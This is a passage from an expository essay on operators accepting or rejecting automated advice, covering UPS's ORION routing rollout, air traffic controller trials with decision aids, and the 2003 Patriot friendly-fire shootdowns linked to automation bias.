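|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E (usual) | 28 | 0 | $28 | $28 | **$28** |
| B, A, C, D, E | 22 | 2 | $23 | **$26** | $30 |
| B, A, C, E, D | 20 | 4 | **$22** | $28 | $36 |

Serving B on the way to A saves six miles and moves two customers by one place each. Swapping D and E as well saves only two more miles and moves two more customers. No route can be shorter than 20 miles, because C is 10 miles away. The program picks the shortest route when *p* is below $1, the middle one when it is between $1 and $3, and the usual one above that. The width of the range matters as much as the price. If a planner let every customer move one place either way for free, the 20-mile route would carry no penalty, so it would be the cheapest at any value of *p*.

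Part of the penalty represents real drawbacks, such as time spent searching the shelves or a customer's annoyance, and that part makes the route more correct. Holland and colleagues say the penalty also helped drivers adjust, because the routes were closer to what they knew. (Air traffic control researchers call such a match with the operator's own way of working strategic conformance.) A penalty larger than the real drawbacks justify makes routes longer in exchange for drivers' acceptance. UPS seems to have treated some of this tradeoff as temporary. BSR reports that the team kept the system easy to explain at first, and added more efficient and less intuitive routes as drivers learned to trust it.

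In October 2007 the team took UPS's vice president of industrial engineering on a simulated delivery round. Halfway through, he stopped the ride and asked whether the company had been telling its drivers "to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it".

### Training people to accept the routes

UPS extended ORION one depot at a time, beginning in 2008 with about 20 drivers in York, Pennsylvania. About 700 people eventually worked on the rollout full time. Preparing one route and its driver took about six days, down from an early estimate of 17. In the report that Low reproduces, the trainers spend the first day correcting maps and asking the driver about small details. On the third day they drive the route themselves in a rental car. On the fourth and fifth they ride with the driver and try to find what ORION is getting wrong, and on the sixth they make a final trip together. The trainers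 therefore checked the program's data against the driver's knowledge before asking the driver to rely on the program.

Every driver also had to take two simulated ORION rides in their own van. The simulator optimised a real set of stops, and the driver followed its sequence on the road.

The team built the routing game to convince managers, few of whom believed that anyone could improve on UPS's methods. The player gets a set of customers with time windows and chooses which to serve first. The computer then works out the best order for the remaining customers and shows the total cost. The player can undo the move and try another. People competed with each other and with the program at meetings for managers of every rank. Levis kept using the idea with outsiders. In his slides *The Road to Optimization* (2018), he asks whether the technology journalist David Pogue can beat ORION, then shows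 the two routes side by side.

In the game, a player immediately sees how the rejected option would have scored, which an operator at work almost never learns. This makes it a good way to discover that an odd-looking order can be efficient. However, the score comes from the program's own formula, so a player gains nothing from knowing that a gate is locked or that a large parcel is blocking the shelves. The game can therefore teach people to accept strange routes that are correct, but not to reject those that are wrong. A contest on real streets could teach both. *ups driving performance by optimizing driver behavior*, an essay on a Harvard website, says that UPS challenged drivers to "beat the system" and, when a driver's route proved faster, used the driver's reasons for deviating to refine ORION. Holland and colleagues report that the game helped managers see that better routes were possible,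 but give no measurement of its effect.

UPS also trained the trainers on its deployment team. Applicants had to pass a certification, and team members could consult nearly 90 video clips, none longer than four minutes. If a route puzzled them or the local staff, they could press a key that sent all its data, with their question, to the operations research group. The experts analysed the solution and replied, and by doing so they also found faults in the data and improved the algorithm. Of all UPS's methods, this came closest to teaching people to tell a strange but correct route from a wrong one, because each answer dealt with a route that had puzzled someone.

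Drivers developed tests of their own. *mistakes to look for in orion*, an unsigned guide written from a driver's point of view, recommends using the ORION computer to display the path from the previous stop when a stop seems out of order. If the path crosses a locked gate or a road that doesn't exist, the map is wrong and management can correct it. The guide gives similar checks for wrong speed limits and misplaced delivery points, but it attributes skipped houses to the algorithm, which nobody in the depot can change. The writer thinks these skips are wasteful and suggests marking two-way streets as one-way on the map to force ORION back into the old order. This would stop some bad routes, but it would also block good ones and put false data into the system.

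### Savings and complaints

ORION cost about $295 million to develop and introduce. By December 2015 it had saved $320 million, and UPS expected full use to save $300–400 million and 100 million miles a year. Spread over 55,000 drivers and 250 working days, 100 million miles is about seven miles per driver per day. UPS values one mile per driver per day at $50 million a year, so the mileage saving would be worth about $350 million, which is consistent with the expected total. A finance group inside UPS with no stake in the project verified the savings.

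It is harder to say how much of this came from the training, because UPS corrected its maps at the same time and planners used ORION's estimates to divide parcels better among vans. BSR also reports that performance fell significantly at early sites after the deployment team left. UPS attributed this to local managers still comparing drivers' results with their past results instead of with ORION's route. It introduced new measures, including the percentage of time a driver followed the program.

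*Meet ORION* (2014), published by TDU, a reform group in the drivers' union, the Teamsters, says that UPS wanted drivers to follow the program 85% of the time, and that managers called in and harassed those who fell below that target. UPS said publicly that drivers should use their own judgement. The handheld computer offered both an ORION route and a conventional one, though a driver who declined ORION had to explain why. A count of how often drivers follow the program treats accepting a wrong route as a success. TDU advised drivers who were given an instruction that made no sense to raise it with management, then work as directed and record it in a logbook. This is wrongful acceptance by someone who knows the output is wrong, because deviating would put the driver at risk and complying would hurt only the company.

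Many of the complaints concerned real errors. Drivers told TDU that ORION had them deliver to both sides of divided roads they couldn't cross, or sent them the wrong way down one-way streets. Large parcels due late in the day blocked the inside of the van. A driver in Low's article said the program had added miles to his urban routes after UPS combined them, and planned more left turns and reversing, though a colleague on a rural route saved over 20 miles a day. Tim Ahn, a driver for 20 years, said ORION had him do things in the morning that he "would not think of doing", but that saved miles later.

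Holland and colleagues concede that "some drivers can do better than ORION", sometimes because the company's data are poor, and that the program misses things a person would easily notice.

Later versions dealt with some of these weaknesses. In 2019 UPS added turn-by-turn directions, which guide drivers to places such as loading docks hidden from the street. In January 2020 it announced that ORION would recalculate routes during the day as traffic and orders changed. Supply Chain Dive reported that by mid-2021, 97% of the vans that used ORION had this version, which cut a further two to four miles per driver. Drivers can no longer study the whole day's final route before setting out, so they have to check strange instructions on the road. *UPS is building a real-time digital twin of its entire logistics network* (Constantin, 2026) describes a larger, more recent system, a model of all UPS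 facilities and package flows that updates every 10 minutes.

### When drivers' changes improve a route

Studies of other companies suggest that drivers' changes usually make routes longer. Li and Phillips, two students at MIT, examined 55,525 routes of a soft-drink company in Mexico and the United States. Drivers changed the planned order on 75% of them. The changed routes were on average 2.6% longer (1.7% in the United States and 12.1% in Mexico), and Li and Phillips concluded that the changes added no economic value. But they measured straight-line distances between stops, which can't show whether a driver found parking or reached a shop when someone was there to take the delivery.

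Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, found a much larger loss in 54,390 routes in Shanghai. They calculated the fastest order of stops from predicted travel times and compared it with what couriers did. Couriers went to the calculated next stop 47% of the time. The rate was 65% with two parcels left and under 30% with 14 or more. Couriers strongly preferred the nearest stop. By the same predictions, the median route they chose took 54% longer than the calculated one. About 6% of routes matched or beat the calculation, including 11.5% of short routes and 0.2% of long ones.

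The 54% probably overstates the loss from the couriers' choices. The researchers did not know what guidance the couriers had, so a courier who "deviated" may never have seen the faster route. Their calculation also left out delivery windows, parking and loading order, which makes it similar to the version of ORION that failed. They counted anyone with more than 11 previous days at work as experienced, so their results for experienced couriers are weak evidence about a driver with 20 years on one route.

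*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, a study of warehouses, explains why some of the changes workers make to a program's instructions help and others don't. Packers at the Chinese company Alibaba departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed the work overall. The study separates information deviations, where the worker knows something the program doesn't and has a better solution, from complexity deviations, where the worker dislikes the instruction or can't carry it out exactly. For a delivery driver, a closed road would be a reason for the first kind, and a feeling that the route zigzags too much would be a reason for the second. That feeling is unreliable with a hundred stops left, because nobody can work out the alternatives in their head. Drivers could reasonably be trained to overrule the program because of a fact they can name, and to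 be slower to do so because of a route's shape.

Some researchers want the program to learn from drivers instead. For a competition run by Amazon and MIT, *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) trained a model on 6,112 sequences that drivers had followed. Drivers' routes can be only slightly slower than the fastest ones. In an example in *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024), an Amazon driver's route would need 177 minutes of travel, compared with 172 for the fastest route.

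Dieter, Caron and Schryen, in *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, predict the driver's likely route and then limit how far the planned route may depart from it. They assume that many drivers share the same knowledge while their preferences vary, so a pattern found across many routes should mostly reflect knowledge. The Shanghai results count against this, since many couriers there seem to share a preference for the nearest stop, which slows them down. A program trained on their routes would copy that preference. Dieter and colleagues accept that only information about why drivers chose their routes could separate knowledge from preference. UPS asks drivers for their reasons when they decline an ORION route, but TDU advises members called in about their ORION results to bring a union steward and keep their answers simple.

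## Air traffic control: controllers who rejected their own solutions

A UPS driver who turns down an ORION route may object to the route itself or to taking orders from a program, and the company's figures don't distinguish between the two. Researchers in air traffic control separated them by recording how controllers solved a problem, then presenting the same solutions to them a few weeks later as a machine's advice. The controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions.

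### One conflict, many solutions

En-route controllers direct aircraft cruising between airports. They must keep every pair at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict arises when two aircraft will break both limits unless the controller acts. The controller resolves it by telling one or both pilots to turn, change speed, climb or descend.

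Suppose aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north, at the same altitude and at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. Each is 40 miles from the point where their paths cross, so they will collide there in five minutes. Ignoring wind and the time a turn takes, any of these instructions would keep them 5 miles apart:

- A turns right by just over 10 degrees and passes behind B.
- A turns left by just over 10 degrees and passes ahead of B.
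- B makes either of those turns instead.
- Both aircraft turn right by just over 5 degrees.
- A slows to 400 knots.

If the controller waits until both aircraft are 20 miles from the crossing, a single turn has to be twice as large. No option is best in every respect. Turning both aircraft shares the delay between them but takes two instructions, and a wider margin adds distance to the flight. Westin (2017) points out in *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, that such problems have no agreed standard for the best solution. A solution is correct if it keeps the aircraft the required distance apart and causes no new conflict. Many solutions meet both conditions, so a valid output that one controller finds unfamiliar may be what another would have done.

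Decision aids for this task have a poor record with controllers. According to Westin, controllers rejected a tool called URET in conflict situations because it did not reflect how they managed them. Another tool, CORA, was designed to avoid this problem by offering about four solutions based on controllers' own rules of thumb. Controllers in small trials liked it overall, but they spent a lot of time searching the list for a solution they preferred and sometimes doubted that a suggestion would work. Preferences also varied by place, with controllers in Lisbon tending to turn aircraft and those in Malmö tending to change their altitude.

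Westin proposed fitting the aid to each individual controller. Strategic conformance covers both the aid's solution and the reasoning that the operator infers behind it. An aid that always sent aircraft A behind aircraft B would conform to one controller's way of working but not another's, even though both controllers keep the aircraft apart.

### A diagram of the safe manoeuvres

A controller who receives a strange instruction needs to know within seconds whether it is safe. Researchers at Delft developed the solution space diagram, which shows this on the radar screen. Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021), in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe how it works. For aircraft A in the example, the steps are:

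1. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B, and two lines from A that just touch it. A will come too close if its velocity relative to B points between the lines.
2. Shift the resulting triangle by B's velocity. It now covers the actual headings and speeds of A that lead to a conflict.
3. Keep only the part of the triangle between A's lowest and highest possible speeds, which form a ring around A.
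4. Repeat this for every other aircraft nearby. Any point in the ring outside all the triangles is a safe heading and speed.

A's velocity is unsafe when the angle between *v*(A) − *v*(B) and the line from A to B is smaller than arcsin(5/*d*), where *d* is the distance between the aircraft in nautical miles. In the example, *d* is 56.6, which gives 5.1 degrees. Because the two aircraft fly at the same speed, turning A rotates the relative velocity by half the angle of the turn, so A has to turn just over 10 degrees.

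A controller can use the diagram to check an instruction without knowing how the machine arrived at it. If the advised heading falls in a gap, aircraft A will stay clear of the other aircraft, however odd the turn looks. A controller with no diagram has to project every aircraft's path mentally, and may fall back on habit when there is no time to do so.

Nunes and colleagues note that the diagram used for this check leaves out altitude and covers only the avoiding manoeuvre, not the turn that brings the aircraft back to its route. It also assumes the other aircraft will stay on their present courses, so a gap is no longer reliable once one of them turns.

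Westin cites earlier experiments in which the diagram reduced novices' workload in heavy traffic and increased the distance between aircraft. Experienced controllers using it chose more cautious solutions, which added miles. But Westin also saw controllers steer aircraft close to the edge of a triangle to save distance, which leaves little room for error. Several controllers said they felt "driven" by the display when busy and did less to assess conflicts themselves.

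### Replaying controllers' own decisions

The MUFASA project, part of a European programme to modernise air traffic management, tested whether controllers would accept a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such machine existed, so the researchers simulated one with recordings of the controllers' own solutions. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) is an early report of the experiment, and Westin's thesis describes it in full.

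Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. Twelve worked en-route positions, three were finishing their training and one worked in a tower. In the first week they resolved conflicts themselves in 16 two-minute scenes, with the solution space diagram to help. The scenes were made from four originals, each rotated to four different angles with the waypoints renamed.

In the fourth week the same controllers worked on the same scenes with what they believed was an automated aid. Its advice was the controller's own earlier solution in half the scenes, and in the other half a colleague's workable solution that differed in the aircraft chosen, the type of instruction or its direction. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject the advice, and could resolve the conflict another way if they rejected it. The researchers told them that the advice would always work but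 might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred.

| | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average rating | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Time taken to accept | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Time taken to reject | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

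The differences in acceptance, agreement and average response time were statistically significant. The percentages come from 512 decisions, but 16 controllers with 16 scenes each would produce only 256, so the number of trials is unclear. In interviews afterwards, controllers said they hadn't recognised any of the advice as their own.

Controllers turned down 43% of their colleagues' solutions and 25% of their own, so they preferred familiar solutions. If they would have turned down a quarter of the advice whatever its origin, the unfamiliarity of a colleague's way of working explains only the other 18 percentage points, less than half of their rejections of colleagues' solutions.

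The amount of traffic affected acceptance almost as much. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenes and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin first suggests that time pressure led them to accept advice before they had fully evaluated it, but later in the thesis prefers the explanation that they evaluated it adequately in both conditions and used the spare time in quiet scenes to try alternatives. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because all the advice was workable and accepting it without evaluation would never have been a mistake.

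For the same reason, every rejection was a wrongful rejection, but these rejections did little harm. The controller lost a few seconds and replaced one workable solution with another, and none of the test conflicts ended with aircraft too close together. A wrongful rejection would do more harm if the machine's solution were better than the controller's, for example because it took account of traffic over a much larger area than the controller can see.

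### Three possible reasons

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), the same researchers, Westin, Borst and Hilburn, tested three explanations for why controllers had rejected their own solutions: controllers solve the same conflict differently over time, they distrust the source of the advice, or the display doesn't let them see why a solution works. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, nine of them trainees.

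To test consistency, all 14 controllers resolved the same right-angled conflict four times. The researchers compared their solutions by four definitions of "the same solution", such as moving the same aircraft or having the moved aircraft pass behind the other. By at least one of these definitions, every controller chose the same solution at least three times out of four.

This is a lenient test. Someone who chose between passing ahead and passing behind by tossing a coin each time would meet it 10 times in 16. Eleven of the 14 controllers met it under that definition, when chance alone would give about nine. Ten controllers chose the same solution all four times under at least one definition, which is better evidence of a personal style.

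Westin's thesis later analysed the recordings from all the experiments. Controllers were fairly consistent in broad choices, such as whether to send an aircraft ahead of or behind another, but not in details such as the direction of a turn or the exact heading. A replay in MUFASA reproduced all the details, including some that the controller might not have chosen again. Controllers also saw how their solutions turned out in the first week and may have changed their minds about some of them. Inconsistency is therefore the best supported of the three explanations. A direct test would check whether the least consistent controllers rejected their own solutions most often.

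To test the second explanation, the researchers gave the five experienced controllers advice, attributing it sometimes to another controller and sometimes to automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, which left almost no rejections to compare. On questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more efficient, and as closer to what they would have done themselves, although the solutions were the same. This looks like mild algorithm aversion that affected their opinions but not their decisions. Some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with, and one said they had "no reason to distrust" it. If any of the advice had been wrong, this habit could have led them to accept it.

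The nine trainees compared two versions of the solution space diagram. One showed only the safe headings at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed the full triangles for all speeds. The trainees found the full version more cluttered but said it made the reasons for a solution easier to understand. They accepted the machine's advice equally often with both. Neither version explained why the machine chose one safe solution over another, so the experiment didn't test that kind of explanation.

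The trainees accepted 14 of 18 solutions in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's. Westin and colleagues say this replicates the MUFASA finding, but the difference is only two decisions and is not statistically significant. The follow-up's groups of five and nine were too small to rule out either distrust of the source or an opaque display as a cause of the original rejections.

### Personal advice and explained advice

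MAHALO, a later European project involving many of the same researchers, compared two ways of making advice acceptable: matching it to the controller, or explaining it. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed simulations from 2022 with 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, who averaged 19 years' experience.

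The controllers first resolved 36 conflicts unaided. Some weeks later they supervised an automated system that handled routine traffic and gave advice on two of the same conflicts. The advice came in three kinds. Personal advice followed the individual's recorded preferences, group advice followed those of the controllers as a whole, and optimised advice ignored both and aimed for short detours without loss of separation. The display showed the advised heading alone, the heading with the solution space diagram, or both plus a sentence that included the distance the advice aimed to keep between the aircraft. Controllers could accept the advice or change it, and in Sweden they could also reject it.

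| Simulation | Distance the optimised advice aimed for (nautical miles) | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | 6.6 | Optimised higher than personal and group |
| Italy, second conflict | 7.7 | No overall difference |
| Sweden, first conflict | 10.7 | Personal and optimised higher than group |
| Sweden, second conflict | 10.5 | Personal and group higher than optimised |

Personal advice did not do clearly better in any of the four, partly because it wasn't very personal. The researchers had too little data to train a model of each controller, so they derived the preferences by hand from six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions. In the first Italian conflict, controllers even rated the optimised advice as closer to their own way of working than the personal advice. The optimised advice also came early and aimed for a small distance in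 Italy, but came late and aimed for a large one in Sweden. The paper's conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable is therefore stronger than these results justify.

Explanation had no overall effect on acceptance or agreement either, and in several comparisons more explanation was associated with less agreement. The researchers found a likely reason when they divided the controllers by how much distance they usually left between aircraft. When shown more information, controllers whose habit was close to the optimised advice generally responded as well or better, while those with different habits generally responded worse. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the first group left the distance unchanged, and the typical controller in the second changed it by 2.6 miles.

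The explanation told controllers how far the machine's choice was from their own. Westin and colleagues conclude that such an explanation should aim to improve understanding, whether or not acceptance rises. An operator who understands the disagreement still has to decide who is right, and this explanation gave no reason to prefer 6.6 miles to 9.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the project's results into design guidelines. They describe AI advice with a grid of four boxes. The AI is "doing the right thing" when its advice matches the controller's preference, whether or not the controller understands the reason, and "doing a strange thing" when it doesn't match. The grid has no box for advice that is both strange and right, so it equates familiar advice with correct advice. On this basis, they conclude that highly personalised advice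 with little explanation brings the greatest benefit.

Cocchioni and colleagues are more careful in their detailed recommendations. They warn that imitating controllers can make the whole system perform worse, and say imitation should not be the main aim. They recommend that a system look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where feasible, and explain any departures from them.

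### Machines that make human mistakes

The air traffic experiments contained no wrong advice, so they can't show whether resemblance helps people reject it. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, studied this with 901 people recruited online. The first 305 judged 50 cases in one of three tasks: whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet again. Their answers showed which cases people found hard.

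The researchers then built decision aids that were equally accurate within each comparison but made different mistakes. One kind erred only on the cases people found hardest, another only on those they found easiest, and a third at random. The other 596 participants answered each question, saw an aid's advice, and answered again. They learned the correct answers in the first 25 cases, then earned or lost money on the next 25.

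People rated the human-like aids as more useful, more predictable and more accurate than the aids with opposite errors, although both kinds were equally accurate. The last two rows of the table come from the researchers' statistical model of when people changed their answers.

| | Aid with human-like errors | Aid with opposite errors |
|---|---|---|
| Aid disagreed with the person's first answer | 26% of cases | 57% of cases |
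| Person switched to the aid's answer after a disagreement | 43% | 26% |
| Switched when the aid was right | 47% | 36% |
| Switched when the aid was wrong | 34% | 12% |

People followed a human-like aid more readily, whether it was right or wrong. When the answer from the aid with opposite errors differed from theirs, they were less likely to switch to it, but its answers differed much more often, including on questions they had got wrong. It therefore improved their accuracy slightly more overall, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

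Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no evidence that people are better at telling good advice from bad when an aid is human-like. The table suggests that they may be worse. People accepted right advice more often than wrong advice by about 13 percentage points with the human-like aid and 23 with the other. This is probably because the other aid made its mistakes on easy questions, where people could see that it was wrong. A human-like aid tends to be wrong when its user is also unsure, so the user is less likely to catch its mistakes.

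But people also kept their own answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and the dissimilar aid was right. These were members of the public working with artificial aids, and professionals with better ways to check an answer might do better.

### Making the machine resemble the operator, or training the operator

There is a reasonable case for air traffic control aids that suggest the solution the controller would choose. When several solutions are equally safe and nearly equally efficient, suggesting the controller's favourite sacrifices little efficiency and saves about a second per decision, which could matter in a crowded sector. It may also persuade controllers to try a new aid. Westin thinks this matching, or strategic conformance, may be most useful when an aid is first introduced, and mainly with experts, since novices haven't yet formed a style to match.

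Imitation discards any solution better than the operator's own, such as a shorter route or one that accounts for a problem building up two sectors away. It also removes a second opinion. A controller who habitually leaves too little room will get advice that does the same, and its familiarity will make the mistake harder to notice. Westin acknowledges that a match can raise trust regardless of how good the advice is. Controllers also work in pairs and hand aircraft over to each other, so they need to understand one another's solutions, and an aid that reinforces personal habits makes this harder.

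Nunes and colleagues describe a hybrid system that compromises between the controller's preference and the optimal solution. In the 2015 follow-up, Westin and colleagues proposed starting with advice that closely matches the controller's own solutions and gradually moving away from them as trust grows, so that the aid trains the controller. UPS similarly held back ORION's least intuitive routes until drivers trusted the program. The danger is that operators learn to trust the aid while it repeats their own ideas, which is no evidence that its different ideas are good. They may then have stopped checking its advice by the time it offers unfamiliar solutions.

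Training the operator to judge unfamiliar solutions keeps the machine's advantages and the second opinion, but it takes time and needs a reliable way to check solutions. The solution space diagram provides one for conflicts at a single altitude. The diagram may also change which solutions look strange. According to the thesis, those who used the full triangles in the trainees' experiment agreed slightly more with colleagues' solutions than with their own, perhaps because the display showed them options they had not considered in the first week. This result came from only nine people.

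None of these experiments trained controllers to tell valid strange advice from invalid, but MUFASA produced half of the material for such training. A colleague's recorded solution is unfamiliar but has already worked in the simulator. An instructor could mix such solutions with others that look equally odd but fail, such as a turn that avoids one aircraft and leads into another that is climbing. Controllers would accept or reject each solution with the diagram in front of them, then watch the result. The climbing aircraft would be important because the diagram leaves out altitude and would show that turn as safe.

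## Patriot missile crews in 2003: trained to accept outputs that were wrong

All of the machine's advice in the air traffic experiments was workable, so accepting it could do no harm. The crews of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, learned to accept their system's output just as readily, but some of it was wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system wrongly reported enemy missiles.

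### Two modes and a borrowed logic

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to six launchers and a control van. The radar follows each object in the sky as a track, and the software classifies the track as, for instance, an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who does nothing therefore rejects the system's output in semi-automatic mode and accepts it in automatic mode.

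John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the developers had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of firing by mistake, because the system would fire only in a nuclear war. Patriot covers the lower sky, which is full of aircraft and much harder to interpret. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning they were unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement under way.

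When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. After the war, the Army was very pleased with the system and relied on automatic mode from then on. Hawley argued against this in a 1992 paper that was not published until after the shootdowns.

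Missiles were rare in the sky over Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. American crews made 11 engagements in all, the other two being the friendly aircraft. The share of engagements that are wrong is

*N* · *e* / (*N* · *e* + *M*),

where *N* is the number of friendly flights, *e* is the chance that a flight ends in a mistaken engagement, and *M* is the number of real missiles engaged. In 2003 *e* was 2 in 41,000, which sounds very safe, but 2 / (2 + 9) = 18% of the engagements were wrong. Had there been 900 missiles among the same number of flights, the share would have been 0.2%. An error rate that is tolerable in a mass missile attack was therefore far too high for Iraq.

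### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at the published speed and height. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it on their screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, got no answer, and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

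The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles mainly by their flight profile. Its criteria were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

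The crew had four ways to find out that the classification was wrong.

| Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Encrypted identification query | The battery sent it, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that its crew could not see |
| Unencrypted identification query | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| A wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery |
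| Waiting | The system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but crews learned to engage early |

The unencrypted query might also have failed if the fault had disabled all of the Tornado's identification equipment. Waiting was the most promising check but also the most frightening, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit the crew's radar. The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably better because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The difference matters for training because a crew can radio a neighbour in a minute but can do little more than read the screen in 10 seconds.

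This output looked normal to the crew, who had trained to recognise the symbol, and it met every condition for firing. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and found no negligence. Teaching operators to question only unfamiliar outputs would not have stopped the crew from shooting down the Tornado.

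### The F-18

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but switched the launchers to standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April this arrangement failed. In Hawley's account, it happened in four steps:

1. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
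2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a possible engagement.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found a US Navy F-18 instead of a missile. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

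NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* gives a different version of the first step. Citing the published summary of the military investigation, it reports that two Patriot batteries mistook the jet itself for an incoming missile. In either version, agreement between the batteries would have looked like confirmation, but two radars running the same software can make the same mistake.

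Nobody in this chain decided to accept the system's output. The tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that meant for a launcher coming off standby. Asking the batteries which mode they were in would have exposed this error in the director's mental model. Operators can abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board of inquiry thought there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers the board's judgement hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

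Hawley maintains that in both shootdowns the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. But NBC News reports that the investigation found soldiers had broken standard launch procedures in the F-18 case. The published summary doesn't specify which procedures, so it is hard to tell how far this weakens Hawley's explanation. The findings also took more than 20 months to appear, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

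Some crews doubted the system during the war. A CBS report, quoted in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes operators who saw false missile tracks and wondered whether the targets were real. The commanders who put launchers on standby evidently had doubts too, but they had no good way to resolve them, and standby only postponed the decision.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before crews can get permission, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the fight. The order was close to a rule that crews reject every output, and it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

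### Why the crews trusted the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out how the Army had got into this position. Vane described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and was troubled by what he called their absolute trust in automation. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiries, interviewing experts and watching crews train.

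The team traced the problem to the design. Developers had automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether a person could do them. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct this, and the information never reached the crews' training or procedures. This gap and the organisation's culture made automation bias more likely. According to Hawley's 2007 report, that culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Defense Science Board likewise found that operators had learned to trust the software.

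The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills", which left little room for judgement. Crews practised fighting an air battle much as they practised setting up the equipment, as a fixed sequence of steps. The board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited preparation. The Royal Air Force's inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado had learned to recognise generic threats, but their training had not focused on the particular threats from Iraq or on identifying false alarms.

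The courses were also short. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) compared them with the preparation for similar jobs.

| Job | Time from starting training to full qualification |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
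| US en-route air traffic controller | 28–40 months |

The American figures include as little as four months of learning on the job, and the enlisted operators spent more than half their 19-week course on maintenance. Hawley and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. The comparison suggests American crews had too little preparation, but it doesn't show that longer training prevents shootdowns. The report gives no error rates for Israeli crews, whose 31 months include service in the enlisted ranks and officer training.

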